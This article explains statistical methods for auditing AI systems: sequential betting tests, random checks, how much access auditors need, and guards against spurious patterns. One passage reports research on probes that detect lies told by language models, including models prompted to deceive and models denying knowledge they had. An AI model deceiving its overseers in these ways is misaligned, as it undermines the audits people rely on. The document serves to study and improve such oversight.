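An audit that can stop at any time is less likely to reject the target within a set number of checks than a test designed for that number. If accuracy in the subgroup really is 60%, the stake reaches 20 within 20 checks about 45% of the time, while a test fixed in advance at 20 checks would reject the target 58% of the time. But an auditor who is betting can continue after an unclear result, and will need about 30 checks on average.

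The bet also has to be roughly right. A bet on 60% accuracy makes money in the long run only if the subgroup's true accuracy is below about 71%, so it loses money on a subgroup with 75% accuracy, even though that is below the target. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the auditor update the accuracy she bets on as results come in. They also let her spread the stake over many possible starting points, so that losses from the early search don't wipe out later gains.

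The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the auditor places every bet before seeing the result and carries every loss forward. An auditor who ran ten separate audits of a sound system and reported only the one with the strongest evidence of a fault could have up to a 40% chance of a false alarm.

### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated how often a system would answer each type correctly, with a target of 85%. Three versions of the system were weak in chemistry, with accuracies of 25–40%, 50–75% and 60–77%, depending on question difficulty. The fourth met the target everywhere. The auditor, a program, used the text of the questions, but not their subject labels, to predict where the system would fail, and updated its predictions after every result. It could label up to 250 cases, and the researchers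 repeated each audit 100 times.

The method that both updated its bets and spread them over starting points detected the fault most often. Strategies fixed in advance, such as sampling evenly from known groups, were much less likely to detect it and often passed the faulty system. An auditor with perfect knowledge of the fault needed only 15 to 25 cases. No method reported a fault in the sound system in 100 runs, which bounds the false-alarm rate at about 3%. However, chemistry made up 42% of the questions, so the auditor had many chances to encounter the fault. A fault that affected 5% of uses would be harder to find.

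The second experiment used a real language-model tool that extracts details such as housing problems and drug use from clinical notes. The researchers had human answers for 81 notes in 28 categories, or 2,268 comparisons. The tool agreed with the human answers 88% of the time, above the target of 83%, so an audit of its average accuracy should have passed it. But agreement was below the target in 11 of the 28 categories, and was 58% in the worst.

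Over 40 runs of up to 400 labels each, the adaptive auditor sampled weaker categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency. The betting method again had the most power and needed the fewest labels of any auditor except one that knew some of the weak categories beforehand. Each category makes up only 3.6% of the comparisons, so a fault confined to one would have been too small to count as a failure mode.

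Stopping early can save far more in other kinds of audit. In *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, González Lara, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025) tested software designed to reveal very little about any individual in its data. Their sequential test found violations with a few hundred examples, while earlier methods needed about 50,000.

Neither experiment by Zhou and colleagues involved human auditors. People who write their own test prompts may be unable to sample fairly from a subgroup or to tell how common it is. In that case, a rejection still shows that the system does badly on some kind of prompt, but such prompts may make up less than 5% of real use.

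### How a weak search passes a faulty system

To test her hypothesis, the auditor makes the opposite bet, that the subgroups she picks meet the target. She can start this bet only after using up her exploration budget, which was 40 checks in the main experiments. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then, because she might still use her remaining checks to find a fault.

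With a target of 80% and a bet on 90%, each success multiplies the stake by 1.125 and each failure halves it. Raising the stake to 20 takes at least 26 successes, so the system can't pass until about 65 checks, but five failures in a row would reject it.

Suppose a chatbot gives acceptable answers to 95% of English questions but only 50% of Welsh ones, and 5% of its users write in Welsh. An auditor who tests only in English would typically pass it after about 80 checks. The test correctly rejects the claim that her strategy would find a fault, but a reader who sees only "passed" could easily conclude that the chatbot has no weak subgroup.

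A pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor's search would find any failure mode that exists. Zhou and colleagues call such a search strategy asymptotically consistent. If some subgroup is below the target, the subgroups that the strategy selects eventually fall below the target too. With such a strategy, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows indefinitely. This result applies only in the long run, so it doesn't establish whether 40 checks are enough. A regulator would need to know how often the auditor finds real faults, which Kaur wants red teams to measure. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring auditor quality to future work.

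Ruling out rare harms still takes many checks with betting. To pass a subgroup at a target failure rate of 0.1%, an auditor who bets that the true rate is 0.01% needs at least 3,327 checks without a failure, compared with 2,995 for a test fixed in advance.

### Why some checks should stay random

An adaptive auditor seeks out failures, so, as with any risk-targeted selection, the share of her checks that fail can't be used as the system's overall failure rate. If she had checked only the clinical tool's worst category, she would have seen errors in 42% of cases, compared with 12% overall.

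If she knows how likely each case was to be chosen, she can correct for this by weighting the results, as testers do with simulated drives. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) combines such weights with predictions of the results, in this estimate from a single label:

μ + (*Y* − *m*(*X*))/*r*(*X*)

Here *Y* is the result for case *X*, *m*(*X*) is a prediction of that result, μ is the average prediction over all cases, and *r*(*X*) is the case's probability of being chosen divided by its probability under uniform sampling. If the auditor has no predictions, the formula reduces to *Y*/*r*.

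*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that in the betting version, the size of a valid bet also depends on the selection probabilities. An auditor who follows hunches usually can't state those probabilities, but she can choose some checks by simple random selection and estimate the average from those alone. The estimate will be rough. If 10 of her 50 checks are random and none fails, the overall failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Random checks also cover cases she had no reason to suspect. Twenty of them have a 64% chance of including at least one case from a subgroup that makes up 5% of uses. The audits of the clinical tool each began with 20 random checks.

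### When more samples can replace access

Auditors usually want to see inside a system, but companies often refuse, to protect trade secrets or private data. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in couldn't query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho tested to what extent extra data or computing power can make up for limited access. For three auditing tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the model each probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it had and how large it was, and ran every combination 64 times.

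The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often a classifier gives a positive answer. New York's required audits of hiring tools compare similar rates. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and allowed the probes 4 to 100 queries to each. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access cut it by only 1 to 3. That makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor can already see those outputs.

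In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. The measure of success was the chance that the probe would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the probe saw only the model's final answers, this chance stayed at about 0.5 even with 1,400 queries to each model. It rose by 0.08 on average when the probe also saw the raw score behind each answer, and by about another 0.11 when it saw the model's internal layers. With this access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

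In the third task, the probes had to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The scores mean the same as before.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, one layer was therefore worth slightly more than 30 times as many transcripts. For Mistral, one of the four models, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

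All of these transcripts contained the kind of lie the probes were trained on, in which a prompt told the model to deceive. On other kinds of lies, such as a model denying knowledge it had, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. Training on more transcripts of the original kind usually made the probes with internal access slightly worse at detecting other kinds of lies, perhaps because they learned details specific to the original kind.

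A regulator negotiating with a company could thus accept more queries in place of internal access for a fairness audit, but not for detecting faked answers. The paper's estimates of how many queries can replace internal access are less reliable, because two of the three tasks used tiny artificial classifiers and a better auditing method might need less access. Some of the charts also show only the best of 64 runs, chosen by its score on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they typically were.

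### Patterns that appear because someone looked for them

The same kind of selection can mislead an auditor who searches finished results for a group with many errors. If she compares error rates for 41 unrelated properties of the questions, each at the 5% level, she should expect about two significant differences even if none of them matters.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a safeguard they call JANUS. The auditor first fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and splits the results into two parts. In the first part, JANUS compares the error rates of questions with and without each property, then shuffles the yes-or-no labels many times to see how large a difference chance alone can produce. The auditor reports a property that stands out only if the second part shows a difference of at least ten percentage points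 in the same direction.

The researchers audited Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on three sets of questions. The first set, which they wrote themselves, had 160 questions about looking up codes in linked tables. The model got 65% wrong when the answer required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% wrong otherwise. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties, five of them related to these long chains. On the other two sets, sampled from the public tests MuSiQue and LongBench v2, it confirmed none. An ordinary search tool, SliceLine, had found groups with error rates of 55–57% and 85–93% in those samples.

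A pattern found in one part of a dataset can fade in another. In a separate analysis of LongBench, questions dense with names had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than other questions in the first part of the data, but only 5 points lower in the second.

To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, so that any remaining pattern was due to chance. They compared JANUS with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, and applied the same second check to both. They also simulated data containing one real difference of ten percentage points.

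| Audit | Questions | Properties | False report, JANUS | False report, standard correction | Real 10-point difference confirmed by JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 160 | 10 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

Without the second check, JANUS would have reported a false pattern in 23% of the LongBench shuffles. Comparing against 1,000 shuffled properties instead of 100 cut its false reports on LongBench from about 8% to 4%, but the older correction still did better. Repantis and colleagues don't claim their method is better.

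The last column matters more when an audit finds no weaknesses. With samples this small, JANUS almost always missed a real difference of ten points. To have an 80% chance of being confirmed, a difference had to reach about 36 points in the first two audits and 46 in the third. The two public tests could therefore contain serious weaknesses that JANUS had little chance of reporting.

The betting method of Zhou and colleagues accounts for the auditor's search differently. She places each bet before seeing the result, so she loses part of her stake whenever she guesses wrong about where the system fails. If her stake reaches 20, she can conclude that some subgroup is below the target, but not necessarily which one, because she may have bet on several. Before naming a subgroup in a report, she should test it again on fresh cases.
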